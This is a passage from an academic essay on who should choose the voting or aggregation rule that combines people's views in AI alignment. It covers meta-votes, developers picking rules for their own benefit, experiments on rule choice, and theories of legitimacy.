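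### Is failing the test a defect?

Koray and Slinko say that a rule that fails to choose itself "rejects itself according to its own rationale." That criticism is fair against some defenses of a rule. Suppose someone defends Borda only on the grounds that whatever wins a Borda count is what the group wants. Ranked pairs wins the Borda count between the two rules, so by that person's own standard the group wants ranked pairs, and they should give up Borda for this request. But if someone defends Borda because it takes account of each person's whole ranking, losing the vote doesn't make that reason false.

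Another example from Koray and Slinko suggests that failing to choose itself can even be to a rule's credit. Three people rank five options. The first two rank them a, b, c, d, e, and the third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Borda picks b, which everyone ranks second. The group then uses Borda to choose between Borda and a dictatorial rule that always follows the first person. The dictatorial rule would pick a, which the first two people prefer to b, so it beats Borda by two votes to one.

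The second person might well refuse to vote that way in practice. They like what the first person wants now, but the rule will also apply to later decisions, on which the two may disagree. Koray's test leaves this out because it ranks rules by their results on a single set of ballots. The omission is serious for an AI system, since one rule may govern the answers to millions of future requests.

People can also object to a rule regardless of what they gain from it. Koray and Slinko discuss work by Nicolas Houy, who assumes that people rank rules by their intrinsic value and ignore the immediate consequences. Someone might reject a dictatorship on ethical grounds even if they stood to gain from it. Koray and Slinko accept that this point is important but reply that people can't ignore consequences completely either. They suggest that future work might combine intrinsic value and consequences.

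A combined view could easily change a meta-vote. If voters consider only results, ranked pairs beats Borda 13 to 10. If two of the 13 thought Borda was fairer and cared about that more than about getting the plain essay, Borda would win 12 to 11. Borda would then pass its own test on ballots where it fails under Koray's version.

The test also assumes that the same rule should be used to choose among chatbot responses and to choose among voting rules. A method that works well for the first may work poorly for the second. Many countries, for example, pass ordinary laws by a simple majority but require more than that for a constitutional amendment. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) allows for separate rules in its related idea of self-stability. A society's voting rule is self-stable if the society would not vote to replace it under its own procedure for change.

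The best case for a meta-vote therefore depends on people having views about rules that go beyond the response they want today. Otherwise, the vote adds no information to the original ballots. Koray's theorem doesn't apply when people have such views, because their rankings of the rules are no longer determined by their rankings of the responses. Arrow's theorem still applies, and views about fairness can form cycles as easily as views about essays. The organizers would still need to choose a counting method before the meta-vote began and defend it on its merits.

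## Do choosers pick the rule that favors them?

Organizers who defend a counting method on its merits also have to persuade people that they didn't choose it for its result. That is hard with the 23 ballots about the abortion essay, because a developer that has seen them can get any response it likes and still give a good reason for its method. If it wants the assistant to decline, it can use instant runoff, which is familiar from public elections and isn't distorted by near-copies of a response. If it wants the plain essay, it can use ranked pairs, which always elects a response that beats every other head to head when there is one. If it wants the essay with the other side's arguments, it can use Borda, which takes account of each person's whole ranking. These reasons are all true, even if the developer actually chose the method for its result.

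The developer has this freedom only on contested requests, where the rules disagree.

### What a developer might want

A company could have a commercial reason to want any of the three responses. Declining avoids headlines about a chatbot that writes propaganda. The plain essay pleases paying users who dislike refusals, and the added arguments may placate politicians who accuse the company of bias.

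Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes how designers could choose a rule that favors them. They could list the ethically defensible ways of combining people's values, work out which would probably deliver the outcome they prefer, and adopt it. They would then have picked "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason." Baum expects extensive biases in any system that a company designs to maximize shareholder value.

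Developers can pick the rule that favors them without being cynical. Part of the case for letting them choose is that they can try several rules and see how each affects a model. But an engineer who trains three models under three rules and keeps the one that behaves best by the company's standards has chosen a rule by its results, even though the engineer may sincerely regard the choice as technical.

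Baum draws his evidence from politics. American politicians redraw electoral districts to suit themselves, and the US parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia match their electoral interests, as their positions on Alaska and Hawaii once did. Authoritarian governments hold sham elections to look legitimate, and he warns that a developer could use a biased consultation in the same way. These cases are good evidence that people with power over electoral rules often abuse it, but weaker evidence about AI companies, because systems that follow society's combined values were still rare when he wrote, and researchers had built most of them for study.

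Outsiders may also want to influence the choice. Baum points out that a hacker could change whose views count, the content of their votes or how the system adds them up. Someone could also deceive or pressure the designers, a tactic known as social engineering. A government that already manipulates its own elections might pressure a developer within its borders. All this would be easier if a few employees picked the rule in private, since an outsider would have only a few people to influence and nobody else would be watching.

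Some attempts to influence the outcome are acceptable. Baum defines manipulation as any action that shifts society's combined values in the direction the actor wants, which includes teaching ethics. Someone therefore needs a standard for separating acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Baum argues that the combined values cannot provide that standard, just as they cannot determine whose views count in the first place.

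### What experts might want

Specialists gain professionally when a developer adopts a rule they have spent years on, and whole fields have similar interests. Conitzer and colleagues, a group that includes several voting theorists, argue that social choice is "well positioned" to address how AI should combine people's views. If developers agree, voting theorists will have more work and more influence. The argument may still be right, and these interests don't affect whether a theorem is true.

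Self-interest and conviction look the same from outside, because people tend to study the rules they think are good. In *Citizens' preferences about voting rules* (2015), Blais, Laslier and colleagues asked French voters to compare four rules. Three are used for presidential elections somewhere in the world. The fourth, approval voting, was not used in any mass election, but they added it for its good theoretical properties. Laslier had earlier co-edited a book about approval voting. Including approval voting could reflect attachment to a favorite rule or a sound judgment about which rules deserve a test, and a reader can't tell which from the study's design.

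Experts can also care about the result. A specialist who dislikes refusals could recommend ranked pairs after seeing the 23 ballots, just as the company could. The voting theorists in Normandy couldn't do this, because they were choosing a rule for electing a mayor without knowing who would run. They still disagreed sharply, so a split among experts isn't evidence that any of them is self-interested.

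A developer can put its advisers in a similar position by asking them to recommend a rule before anyone sees the ballots. The advisers then can't pick a rule for the result it would produce. The developer still has some chance to do so, because it decides whom to ask and can often guess what they will recommend.

### Choosing without knowing which side you will be on

Voters have interests too, but James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that self-interested people can still choose fair rules. Someone choosing a rule for many future decisions doesn't know whether they will be in the majority or the minority on each one. A rule that helps majorities exploit minorities could hurt them as easily as help them, so it is in their interest to choose a rule that treats everyone reasonably.

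Douglas Rae turned this into a calculation in 1969. He assumed that people want to keep the group from adopting changes they oppose or rejecting changes they support. For example, five people could be deciding on proposed changes to an assistant, each with a 50% chance of supporting any given change.

Under simple majority, a supporter loses if at most one of the other four agrees, which happens in 5 of 16 equally likely cases. An opponent loses if at least three of the other four support the change, also 5 of 16 cases, so everyone loses 31.25 percent of the time. If four people must agree, a supporter loses in 11 of 16 cases and an opponent in only one, for an average of 37.5 percent. Under unanimity, a supporter loses in 15 of 16 cases and an opponent never does, for an average of 46.9 percent. Each extra vote required raises a supporter's chance of losing more than it lowers an opponent's,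 so all five should choose simple majority.

Now suppose all five know that one of them, the dissenter, supports changes with probability 0.2 and that the other four each support them with probability 0.6.

| Votes needed for a change | Defeats if everyone supports half of all changes | Defeats for the dissenter | Defeats for each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31.25% | 41.6% | 29.8% |
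| 4 | 37.5% | 20.9% | 43.6% |
| 5 | 46.9% | 17.4% | 57.4% |

The dissenter wants unanimity, which would cut her defeats by more than half, while the other four want simple majority, which almost halves theirs. When they vote on which rule to use, simple majority wins four to one, so the person who most needs the protection of unanimity doesn't get it.

The dissenter would do no better if the five chose the rule knowing that one of them would turn out to be the dissenter but not which one. Each could then expect to lose 32.1 percent of the time under simple majority, 39 percent if four must agree and 49.4 percent under unanimity. They would still choose simple majority, because Rae's calculation counts all defeats equally and simple majority causes the dissenter fewer extra defeats than a stricter rule would cause the other four combined.

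The answer changes if some defeats are worse than others. Suppose a change imposed on the dissenter is as bad as three ordinary defeats. Each person's expected loss, measured in ordinary defeats per 100 decisions, is then 47.3 under simple majority, 43.2 if four must agree and 49.4 under unanimity. All five would choose to require four votes out of self-interest, which would halve the dissenter's defeats. But if they learned who the dissenter was before choosing, the other four would go back to simple majority.

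Uncertainty can therefore protect a minority only while people don't know whether they belong to it, and only if they consider how badly a defeat could hurt them.

This argument seems to fit a rule for an AI system well, because the rule will govern thousands of answers to requests that nobody can list in advance. Engelmann and Grüner (2017) note in *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms* that people can agree on an efficient rule more easily when it will cover many decisions over a long time. A person who can't tell whether instant runoff will help or hurt them on the next contested request has little selfish reason to choose it.

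But making many decisions removes only the uncertainty that comes from luck. If the five people make 1,000 separate decisions by simple majority, the dissenter can expect to lose about 416 of them and each of the others about 298, and chance will seldom move either figure by much more than 30. People who belong to a small religion, or whose politics are unusual where they live, often know that the majority will disagree with them on many requests, even if they don't know what the requests will be. For them, the result of a rule is more predictable when it covers thousands of answers than when it covers one.

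### Experiments on choosing a rule

Laboratory experiments have tested how people choose rules when they already know what they stand to gain. Engelmann and Grüner put people in groups of five that had to adopt or reject a proposal. Adoption gave each member a private payoff between -€7 and €7, while rejection paid everyone nothing. After learning their own payoffs, participants each suggested how many votes adoption should require, from one to five. The computer applied one of the five suggestions, and the group then voted.

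A selfish person who would gain from adoption should propose that one vote is enough, because they can cast it themselves. A selfish person who would lose should propose requiring five, because their own vote can then block adoption. If they propose anything else and the computer picks it, they can't be sure of getting the outcome they want.

The 45 participants played 15 rounds each. Only 4.3 percent of their votes went against their own payoff, but 25.4 percent of the rules they proposed were not the selfish choice. Engelmann and Grüner suggest that people may feel they should choose a rule on principle, but that voting selfishly under it is more acceptable.

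This generosity depended on the stakes. When participants stood to gain or lose 50 cents or less, 28.7 percent proposed either simple majority or the step between it and the selfish rule. When at least €1 was at stake, about four in five or more made the selfish proposal every time. Some of the other proposals were probably mistakes, since about 7 percent of proposals favored the outcome that would cost the participant money.

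A second version, with 55 new participants, is closer to the problem of protecting minorities. Each person had a 20 percent chance of gaining €14 from adoption and an 80 percent chance of losing €1. Adoption raised the group's total whenever at least one person stood to gain €14, so the best rule for the group was to require only one vote in favor. If everyone votes selfishly, people earn an average of €2.33 each under that rule, compared with €0.48 under simple majority.

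| Votes the participant proposed to require | Participants who would lose €1 | Participants who would gain €14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 149 |
| 2 | 72 | 5 |
| 3 | 58 | 10 |
| 4 | 38 | 4 |
| 5 | 365 | 1 |

Among those who would lose €1, 19 percent proposed the rule that was best for the group and worst for themselves, while 56 percent proposed the selfish one. People can therefore knowingly choose a rule that protects others and costs them money, but most in this experiment did not.

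The result of a meta-vote also depends on how it is counted. If all 825 proposals had been ballots in one large vote, plurality would have picked unanimity, with 366 ballots, while the median would have been three votes, a simple majority. Neither method would have picked the rule that was best for the group.

Letting people choose the rule didn't clearly leave them better off. Their average payoff was €0.47 a round higher than in a third version with a fixed simple majority, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. People who would lose €1 voted for adoption more often under the fixed rule. Engelmann and Grüner suspect that those who had proposed a generous rule felt entitled to vote selfishly afterward. Because of a programming error, the computer did not pick among the proposals at random, but their checks found little sign that this affected behavior.

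Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote?*, compared the same people's choices before and after they learned their stakes. The 150 participants decided in groups of three whether to carry out a project that would pay or cost each of them between €1 and €7. In each round they chose between two of four methods:

- simple majority voting
- a method from economic theory in which people report how much the project is worth to them, the project goes ahead if the total is positive, and payments between members reward honest reports
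- never carrying out the project
- flipping a coin

The computer then applied the choice of one randomly selected member. Participants made 12 choices before learning their own stake and six after.

Before they knew their stakes, participants overwhelmingly preferred the two methods that used their views to the two that ignored them. Once they knew, those who stood to lose mostly switched to the method that never carried out the project. People who stood to lose €2 or €7 chose it all 51 times it was available. People who stood to gain preferred even a coin flip to certain rejection. Hoffmann and Renes conclude that narrow self-interest was the most important predictor of people's choices, and they found no sign that concern for equality affected those choices.

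The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The smallest stake in Hoffmann and Renes's experiment was €1, and in the first version of Engelmann and Grüner's experiment people rarely made generous proposals at that level either. They were generous toward those who could gain €14, however, so the results still differ. Hoffmann and Renes suggest that their participants may have seen little difference in fairness between the four methods, or that a one-in-three chance of deciding the method may have outweighed social concerns. Their participants also always made the uninformed choices first, though the researchers saw no sign that the order mattered.

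When the alternative was a coin flip instead of certain rejection, people with something to lose generally accepted majority voting, even though they knew their stakes. Refusing no longer guaranteed the outcome they preferred. This result is encouraging for meta-votes. If a failed meta-vote leaves an assistant as it is, people who like its current behavior have a reason to make the vote fail. They would have less reason if they couldn't predict what would happen after it failed.

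People who don't know their own stake don't always choose well either. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) studied people who chose voting thresholds before learning their own position. According to a summary by Hoffmann and Renes, concern for strongly affected minorities influenced the choices, but groups still lost more than a third of the expected benefit on average because they chose poor rules.

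All these experiments involved a few euros and one decision at a time. People choosing a rule for an AI system that many others will use might take the choice more seriously than they would a decision about €14, or give it less thought.

### Voters, politicians and parties

Studies of real elections also find self-interest, though less among ordinary voters than among politicians. During the 2012 French presidential election, Blais and colleagues set up a website where people could vote for the real candidates under four rules and then say which rule they liked best. The rules were plurality, instant runoff, approval voting and the official two-round system, in which the top two candidates meet in a runoff if nobody wins a majority.

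Of more than 5,150 participants, about 40 percent preferred instant runoff and about a quarter preferred the official system, which favors the two main parties. Supporters of those parties' candidates, François Hollande and Nicolas Sarkozy, were about 20 percentage points more likely to prefer the official system than other participants, after Blais and colleagues adjusted for social background. Values also seemed to matter, since right-wing voters were about 10 points more likely to prefer a rule that lets people vote for only one candidate at a time.

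The website's visitors were not a random sample of French voters, and Hollande supporters might like the official system for reasons unrelated to his chances. Still, 20 points is a large gap, and it appeared in attitudes to the rule whose effects people knew best. Blais and colleagues didn't expect participants to work out which candidates the unfamiliar rules would help, so they tested for self-interest only in views of the official system.

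Few members of the public could predict how Borda or ranked pairs would change a chatbot's behavior. Their ignorance could make them choose more impartially, much as Buchanan and Tullock hoped. A developer that can test each rule on its own models could instead choose the one that favors it. But the public may not stay ignorant, since an advocacy group could work out each rule's effects and tell its supporters which one to back.

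Blais and colleagues also review earlier research. When Colorado voted in 2004 on dividing its presidential electors in proportion to the vote, people whose party usually lost their state were much more likely to support the idea than people whose party usually won it. Another American study of four proposed reforms found only mixed evidence that electoral losers favor change.

The least selfish choosers in this research were members of citizens' assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. They were randomly selected and spent almost a year studying electoral systems before recommending one. The researchers who followed them concluded that members based their decisions on democratic principles and that partisanship seemed to have no effect. This is good evidence for holding a meta-vote in an assembly instead of an app, although people willing to spend most of a year studying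 voting rules may already be unusually public-spirited.

Politicians have more at stake. The review by Blais and colleagues also covers a survey of candidates and legislators in Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Whether they had won or lost was a key predictor of their support for electoral reform, and their values had a sizable separate effect.

Political scientists have used similar interests to explain countries' choice of electoral systems. Carles Boix argued in 1999 that established parties in early twentieth-century Europe adopted proportional representation when socialist parties were growing and no older party was strong enough to unite anti-socialist voters. Kenneth Benoit proposed in 2004 that a system changes when parties with the power to change it expect to win more seats under another one. Josep Colomer argued in 2005 that the number of parties shapes the choice of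 system at least as much as the reverse. Large parties keep rules that shut out small ones, and where there are many parties, they tend to choose proportional rules.

An AI developer resembles a governing party in these accounts. It can change the rule, it can estimate how each alternative would affect it, and it has a stake in the outcome. Unlike a party, which must persuade a legislature or an electorate to accept the change, a developer can usually change its rule without telling anyone.

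### Choosing early and publishing the alternatives

One remedy is to commit to a rule before collecting any input. A developer that had announced it would use ranked pairs could not have switched to instant runoff after seeing that the 23 people's ballots would make the assistant write the plain essay.

For this to work, the announcement has to cover the rule and how the developer will identify invalid ballots, identify duplicate responses and break ties. A developer that has committed only to ranked pairs can still decide these things later, and any of these decisions could change the winner. The developer should also promise to publish the result of the first consultation, because otherwise it could hold several and report only the result it liked.

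Even if the rule must be completely fixed before people vote, a developer with years of user feedback can often predict roughly how they will vote, and it could learn more from a pilot survey. Committing early therefore restrains an experienced company less than it restrains the public.

Committing to a rule early also has a drawback, because the best rule can depend on what people turn out to want. In the experiment with gains of €14 and losses of €1, groups committed to simple majority would have lost most of the available benefit. In practice, people often set rules when they already know what they want. Engelmann and Grüner give the example of the US Congress. They quote Robert Michel, a former minority leader, who said "Who rules House procedures rules the House," and they note that each house sets its own procedures, often case by case.

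A developer could partly avoid this problem by hiding the names of the responses from whoever picks the rule. Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs are all neutral, so a chooser needs to see only the pattern of the rankings. A panel could learn that nine people rank the responses Y, Z, X without learning that X is a refusal. The panel could then fit the rule to that pattern, with less chance to steer the assistant. Someone who knows public opinion well might still guess which response is which.

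The other remedy is to publish the results rival rules would have given. For the 23 ballots, a developer that used ranked pairs would also report what instant runoff and Borda would have picked. If every serious rule picked the same response, the report would show that the developer gained nothing by its choice of rule. If the rules picked different responses, the developer would have to give a reason for its rule that doesn't depend on the result, and people could check whether the developer follows the same reason next time.

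A series of such reports could reveal a pattern that one report can't. Suppose a developer varies its rule across five contested requests. For each request, three rival rules pick three different responses, and the rule the developer uses always picks the one that suits its business. If the developer chose rules without regard to its interests, and each response was equally likely to win, this would happen in about one in 243 such series.

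The developer could weaken the comparison by including only rival rules that agree with its own, so an outsider should choose the rivals or have the ballots to test others. Huang and colleagues published their votes and code, which allows such tests. Publication can also increase resentment, because people who wanted the assistant to decline would learn that a respectable rule would have given them that result. But secrecy would leave them unable to tell a fair choice from a rigged one.

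The organizers of a meta-vote should publish a comparison of each rule's result only after people have chosen a rule, so that it can expose self-interest without encouraging it. If they publish the results before the vote, people can back the rule that gives them the response they want.

Neither remedy would help the dissenter in the group of five. The group could choose simple majority before voting on any change, publish the result under every rival rule, and still defeat her 41.6 percent of the time. Even though nobody had manipulated anything, she could still ask why a rule that suits the other four should bind her.

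## Whose choice of rule is legitimate?

The dissenter might go along with simple majority because she likes the other four, or because leaving the group would be a nuisance. Such acceptance doesn't show that their choice was legitimate, meaning that they had a right to choose the rule for her.

Many writers use "legitimacy" for both. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) follows the sociologists Max Weber and David Beetham in defining legitimacy as a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. Such a belief is a form of acceptance, and people can be wrong to hold it.

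Whether people accept a rule is a separate question from whether whoever chose it had the right to. Suppose a developer combines people's views with a Borda count and tells nobody, and users love the resulting assistant. The users have accepted the product, but they can't have authorized a rule they never heard of. Now suppose a legislature passes a law requiring ranked pairs after open debate, and a popular broadcaster then convinces half the country, falsely, that the method is rigged. Many people stop accepting the rule, but the legislature has as much right to pass the law as before.

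A good product didn't secure public acceptance for social media companies either. Abiri points out that platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organize, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. Some firms responded with written policies, appeals and, in Meta's case, a court-like Oversight Board. Abiri thinks such procedures can justify how a company uses its power, but not why it has that power. Likewise, a developer that explained its aggregation rule and heard complaints about it would still not have justified its power to choose the rule.

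A legitimately chosen rule can still be a bad one. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for AI that follows people's aspirations instead of their flaws, notes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. A properly run vote on which rule to use could pick plurality, which none of the 22 voting specialists in Normandy approved.

### Equal say

On one account, the right to choose rests on equality. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority voting as a way for people who disagree to act together while giving each person's judgment the same weight. Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, argues that people tend to misjudge interests unlike their own, so a society treats its members as equals by giving them equal shares in its decisions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies similar reasons to AI. He adds that a vote shows people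 have actively endorsed a principle, and that this endorsement makes it binding in a way that a good argument for it does not.

On this account, developers or experts who choose the rule give their own judgment more weight than everyone else's, however wisely they choose. Their choice would be legitimate only if an electorate of equals had authorized them to make it.

Equality settles who should vote but not how to count the votes, since Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs all treat voters alike.

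Public input must also give people a meaningful say. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, compare two ways of deciding whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on a transplant list. In a referendum, people debate a stated policy and know what their votes will do. If a developer instead trains a model on people's judgments about individual patients, nobody can debate the policy beforehand, because it doesn't exist until training ends, and participants can't tell how their answers shaped it. Schuster and Kilov conclude that providing these judgments isn't really voting, and that training on human ratings has the same defect.

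Their objection applies directly to a hidden aggregation rule. A voter who ranks declining second gives it a point under Borda and nothing under plurality, so she doesn't know how her ballot counts unless she knows the rule.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that this criticism confuses deciding which norms a model should have with training them into it. Either experts or the public can decide on the norms beforehand. That is true of a written list of principles but less true of ratings, because standard training combines conflicting ratings in roughly the way the Borda count does. Even if the public chose every rating, it would not have chosen how to combine them unless someone had asked it about that too.

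### Good results

On a second account, whoever is likely to choose well has the right to choose. The democratic version often relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has a better than even chance of getting it right. A majority is then more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. The majority in a group of 23 is right about 84 percent of the time if each person is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 16 percent of the time if each is right 40 percent of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't support letting the public choose when its members share a mistake.

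The theorem also applies to experts, as Steingrüber and Baum point out. If five experts are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 94 percent of the time. Matching that would take about 60 of the less reliable voters.

The theorem also requires a correct answer, and it isn't clear that "which aggregation rule should we use?" has one. Parts of the question do, such as whether near-copies can change a Borda winner. That can be proved or disproved, so specialists should settle it. But Laslier and Felsenthal disagreed about whether a large minority's strong preference should outweigh a majority's slight one. Schuster and Kilov contrast moral experts with dermatologists, who can biopsy a mole when they disagree about it. Laslier and Felsenthal have no comparable test to settle their disagreement.

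The political philosopher David Estlund thinks voting has authority partly because it makes better decisions than a random choice would. But he denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. He thinks power over people needs a justification that no reasonable person would reject, and even if some people are wiser, others can reasonably reject any particular list of who they are. By his standard, a panel's expertise is a good reason to consider its advice, but does not by itself oblige anyone to obey it.

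Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts could also justify their choice of rule with a method designed for moral uncertainty, which scores each option under several moral views and weights the scores by how plausible each view is. Suppose an expert is 70 percent confident that head-to-head majorities should prevail and 30 percent confident that each person's whole ranking should count. If ranked pairs scores 10 under the first view and 2 under the second, while Borda scores 6 and 9, ranked pairs wins by 7.6 to 6.9.

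But if the expert doubles the second view's scores, on the grounds that more is at stake if it is true, Borda wins by 9.6 to 8.2. The method is a rule for aggregating moral theories, and someone has to choose its scales. Gabriel adds that an expert who relies on such a method must still justify the result to people who find different theories plausible.

The argument from good results can also favor the public because people often know their own interests better than experts do. The poorer students in the Pell Grant example would have noticed that they needed the information. Steingrüber and Baum warn that defenders of this argument must deal with cases in which people seem to vote against their own interests. Defenders must also show that experts couldn't learn the same things by asking the public.

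### Reasons the losers could accept

John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas ask how those in power can justify themselves to people who disagree with them. Rawls thought free people will always hold different reasonable beliefs about how to live, so a society's basic rules need reasons that people with different beliefs could accept. Habermas thought a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and rational discussion.

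Gabriel applies Rawls's approach to AI. He argues that even someone who had discovered the true morality couldn't persuade everyone of it, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on those who disagree. He looks instead for principles that people can regard as fair despite their disagreements. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling argue that goals such as making AI "helpful, honest and harmless" have the wrong kind of justification, because they neglect what developers owe to the people an AI's actions affect. They propose treating people's claims fairly and aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes.

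Public justification limits the reasons a chooser can give more than it limits who can choose. A developer can't justify its rule to the people who lost by saying that it is good for revenue. An expert can't do so just by asking them to trust the profession, and a majority can't do so just by pointing out that it is larger, but any of the three could offer a better reason.

The group of five shows what one might look like. Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, and thought they would pay special attention to the worst position they might end up in. Under simple majority, the dissenter is in that position. But under any stricter rule, each of the other four would lose more often than she does now, so they can tell her that protecting her would leave someone else worse off than she is.

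That answer is reasonable, but it fails if a change imposed on her is as bad as three ordinary defeats. She is then far worse off under simple majority than anyone would be under a rule requiring four votes, so the same argument supports the stricter rule. To justify the choice of rule to her, the others have to find out how much she loses.

Some writers would replace aggregation with agreement. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) want everyone with a stake to negotiate standards suited to each system's role, with different systems serving different purposes. This could reduce the number of contested requests, since people who disagree about abortion may still agree on what a good research assistant does. But they would still need a rule for cases where they can't agree. Requiring everyone's consent is itself an aggregation rule, and it favors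 whatever the assistant already does.

### Is an aggregation rule important enough?

Gabriel, developing an idea from Mahendra Prasad, distinguishes two levels of rules. People may delegate the choice of rules that help an AI carry out low-level goals, but the higher-level rules, or "constitution", that fix its fundamental goals, behavior and internal governance need stronger forms of endorsement.

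He doesn't say where an aggregation rule belongs. An engineer could reasonably regard the rule as a technical step, since it contains no instructions about abortion or essays, but the formula in Anthropic's public consultation determined which statements entered the constitution. If a constitution needs strong endorsement, it would be odd to leave the choice of that formula to whoever happened to be running the project.

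A sensible test of whether a rule is high-level or low-level is what would change if someone replaced it. When two friends ask an assistant to pick a film, switching from the highest total rating to the least-misery rule affects one evening, and they can reject the suggestion, so the rule is low-level. A rule that selects principles for a model with millions of users is high-level, at least when some of the candidate principles are contested. The way a reward model combines conflicting ratings is also high-level, even though it looks like the most technical step.

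It is harder to say who should choose tie-breaking rules and cutoffs. They usually don't affect the result, but occasionally they determine it, as the tie-break does when Copeland's rule is used on the 23 ballots. A developer can't always tell in advance which of these details will matter. That is a reason to let outsiders inspect them, even when nobody votes on them.

A rule can gain stronger endorsement without a meta-vote. Gabriel leaves open who should take part in such a vote and how they should vote, and he expects the paradoxes of social choice to return there. He hopes people can compare the proposals through public debate and build support for the ones that work best. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favors principles that emerge from fair deliberation and that people actively endorse. Gabriel also thinks less powerful systems may not need this kind of legitimacy.

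### Can't users just leave?

A private company can object that it isn't a government. A vegan supermarket doesn't hold a vote on whether to sell meat, and customers who want meat go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum argue that if an AI shopping assistant refuses to order meat, the company hasn't coerced anyone as long as people can easily use another assistant or buy the meat themselves. Coercion begins when that assistant becomes the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, so that avoiding it seriously disadvantages people.

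Preventing monopoly would therefore remove part of the case for a public vote, and it would help experts and developers as much as the public. But having several companies is not enough. Steingrüber and Baum also worry about systems that are too uniformly aligned. If every developer fits a standard reward model to similar ratings, a user who switches companies may find much the same aggregation rule at the next one.

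Users also can't choose a product for its rule if they can't see the rule. A customer notices that a supermarket sells no meat, but a user who gets the plain essay doesn't learn whether instant runoff would have produced a refusal.

The supermarket comparison is weakest for people who never chose the product. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. Their example is a recommendation system that increases engagement on a social network, as its operator wants, but also increases political polarization. People who never opened an account also have to live with the polarization and can't opt out of it.

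The choice of rule isn't purely the company's business, because it also affects people who don't use its AI. Those effects justify some public authority over the choice, which a legislature or a regulator could exercise, but they don't establish that the public should vote on aggregation rules. Factories also harm people who buy nothing from them, and governments usually respond with regulation rather than a referendum.

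How much authority each group has over the rule should depend on where the AI system operates. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI in society's basic institutions must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the people who are worst off. This standard clearly applies to an assistant that a welfare office uses to decide claims, but not to a novelty chatbot. It probably also applies to a general assistant that employers, schools and government offices all build on, even if its developer thinks of it as a consumer product.

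### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes giving more people more involvement in more decisions about AI. Some of his five objections apply more strongly than others to a vote on an aggregation rule.

He first argues that the call for participation has weak grounds because it doesn't respond to a real demand for legitimacy. Such a demand arises when an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or organizes cooperation among them, and he thinks an AI system by itself does none of these. That may be true of a model no institution has put to use, but the argument is less convincing once an institution uses a model to screen job applicants or decide claims, because the way the model weighs conflicting views becomes part of how the institution treats people.

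Himmelreich also regards broad participation as redundant because governments already have ways to control technology. This argument holds where an authority reviews the choice of rule. A discrimination law might cover a chatbot that harms one group, but it wouldn't settle whether a developer should use Borda or ranked pairs on a request where both are lawful.

His third objection is that participation takes time and money, which creates injustices of its own. People with spare time and education find it easier to take part, and money spent on consultations can't go to anything else. This is a strong argument against public votes at every stage of development, but a much weaker one against a single vote on a rule that will govern millions of answers, especially if the organizers pay a random sample of people to take part.

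His fourth objection is that participation is morally shortsighted, which leads to popular oversights and new moral problems. His fifth is that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. The Pell Grant case supports both objections, because a majority vote among all customers could easily leave the poorer students' loss in place. A regulator who required the chatbot to mention aid would help them sooner than a meta-vote.

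Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Under this approach, an agency could consult the public, choose an aggregation rule, publish its reasons and answer to elected politicians. This is a plausible alternative to both a company's private choice and a mass ballot, but it assumes the agency has the knowledge and power to supervise developers.

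In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight skeptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken, though they accept that democratization may have real drawbacks. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Himmelreich says the question is more about how to democratize AI than whether to.

### Do people accept results better after choosing the method?

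Even if a meta-vote isn't the only legitimate way to choose a rule, it could still make the losers more willing to accept the results. Abiri relies on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unfavorable decisions more readily when authorities explain them and treat people neutrally and with respect. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues challenged the importance of this effect in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). In many experiments, some with hypothetical cases and some in the field, fair procedures made people more willing to accept decisions, but getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. The experiments did not test whether people accept a decision more readily when they have chosen the method behind it.

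In an earlier field experiment, published in 2012, Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson randomly assigned different ways of making a group decision. Personal involvement did the most to make people see the decision as legitimate. This is encouraging for public input, but the participants were involved in choosing an outcome, while the researchers chose the procedures.

Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman came closer to testing the choice of a rule in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Participants in groups of four played a game in which each could gain by exploiting a partner who cooperated. They then voted on whether to change the payoffs to remove that gain. A computer followed the majority in some groups and decided at random in others. The change increased cooperation about 40 percent more when the group had voted it in than when the computer had imposed it. Because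 everyone voted in both cases, the researchers could check that the difference didn't arise simply because cooperative people favored the change.

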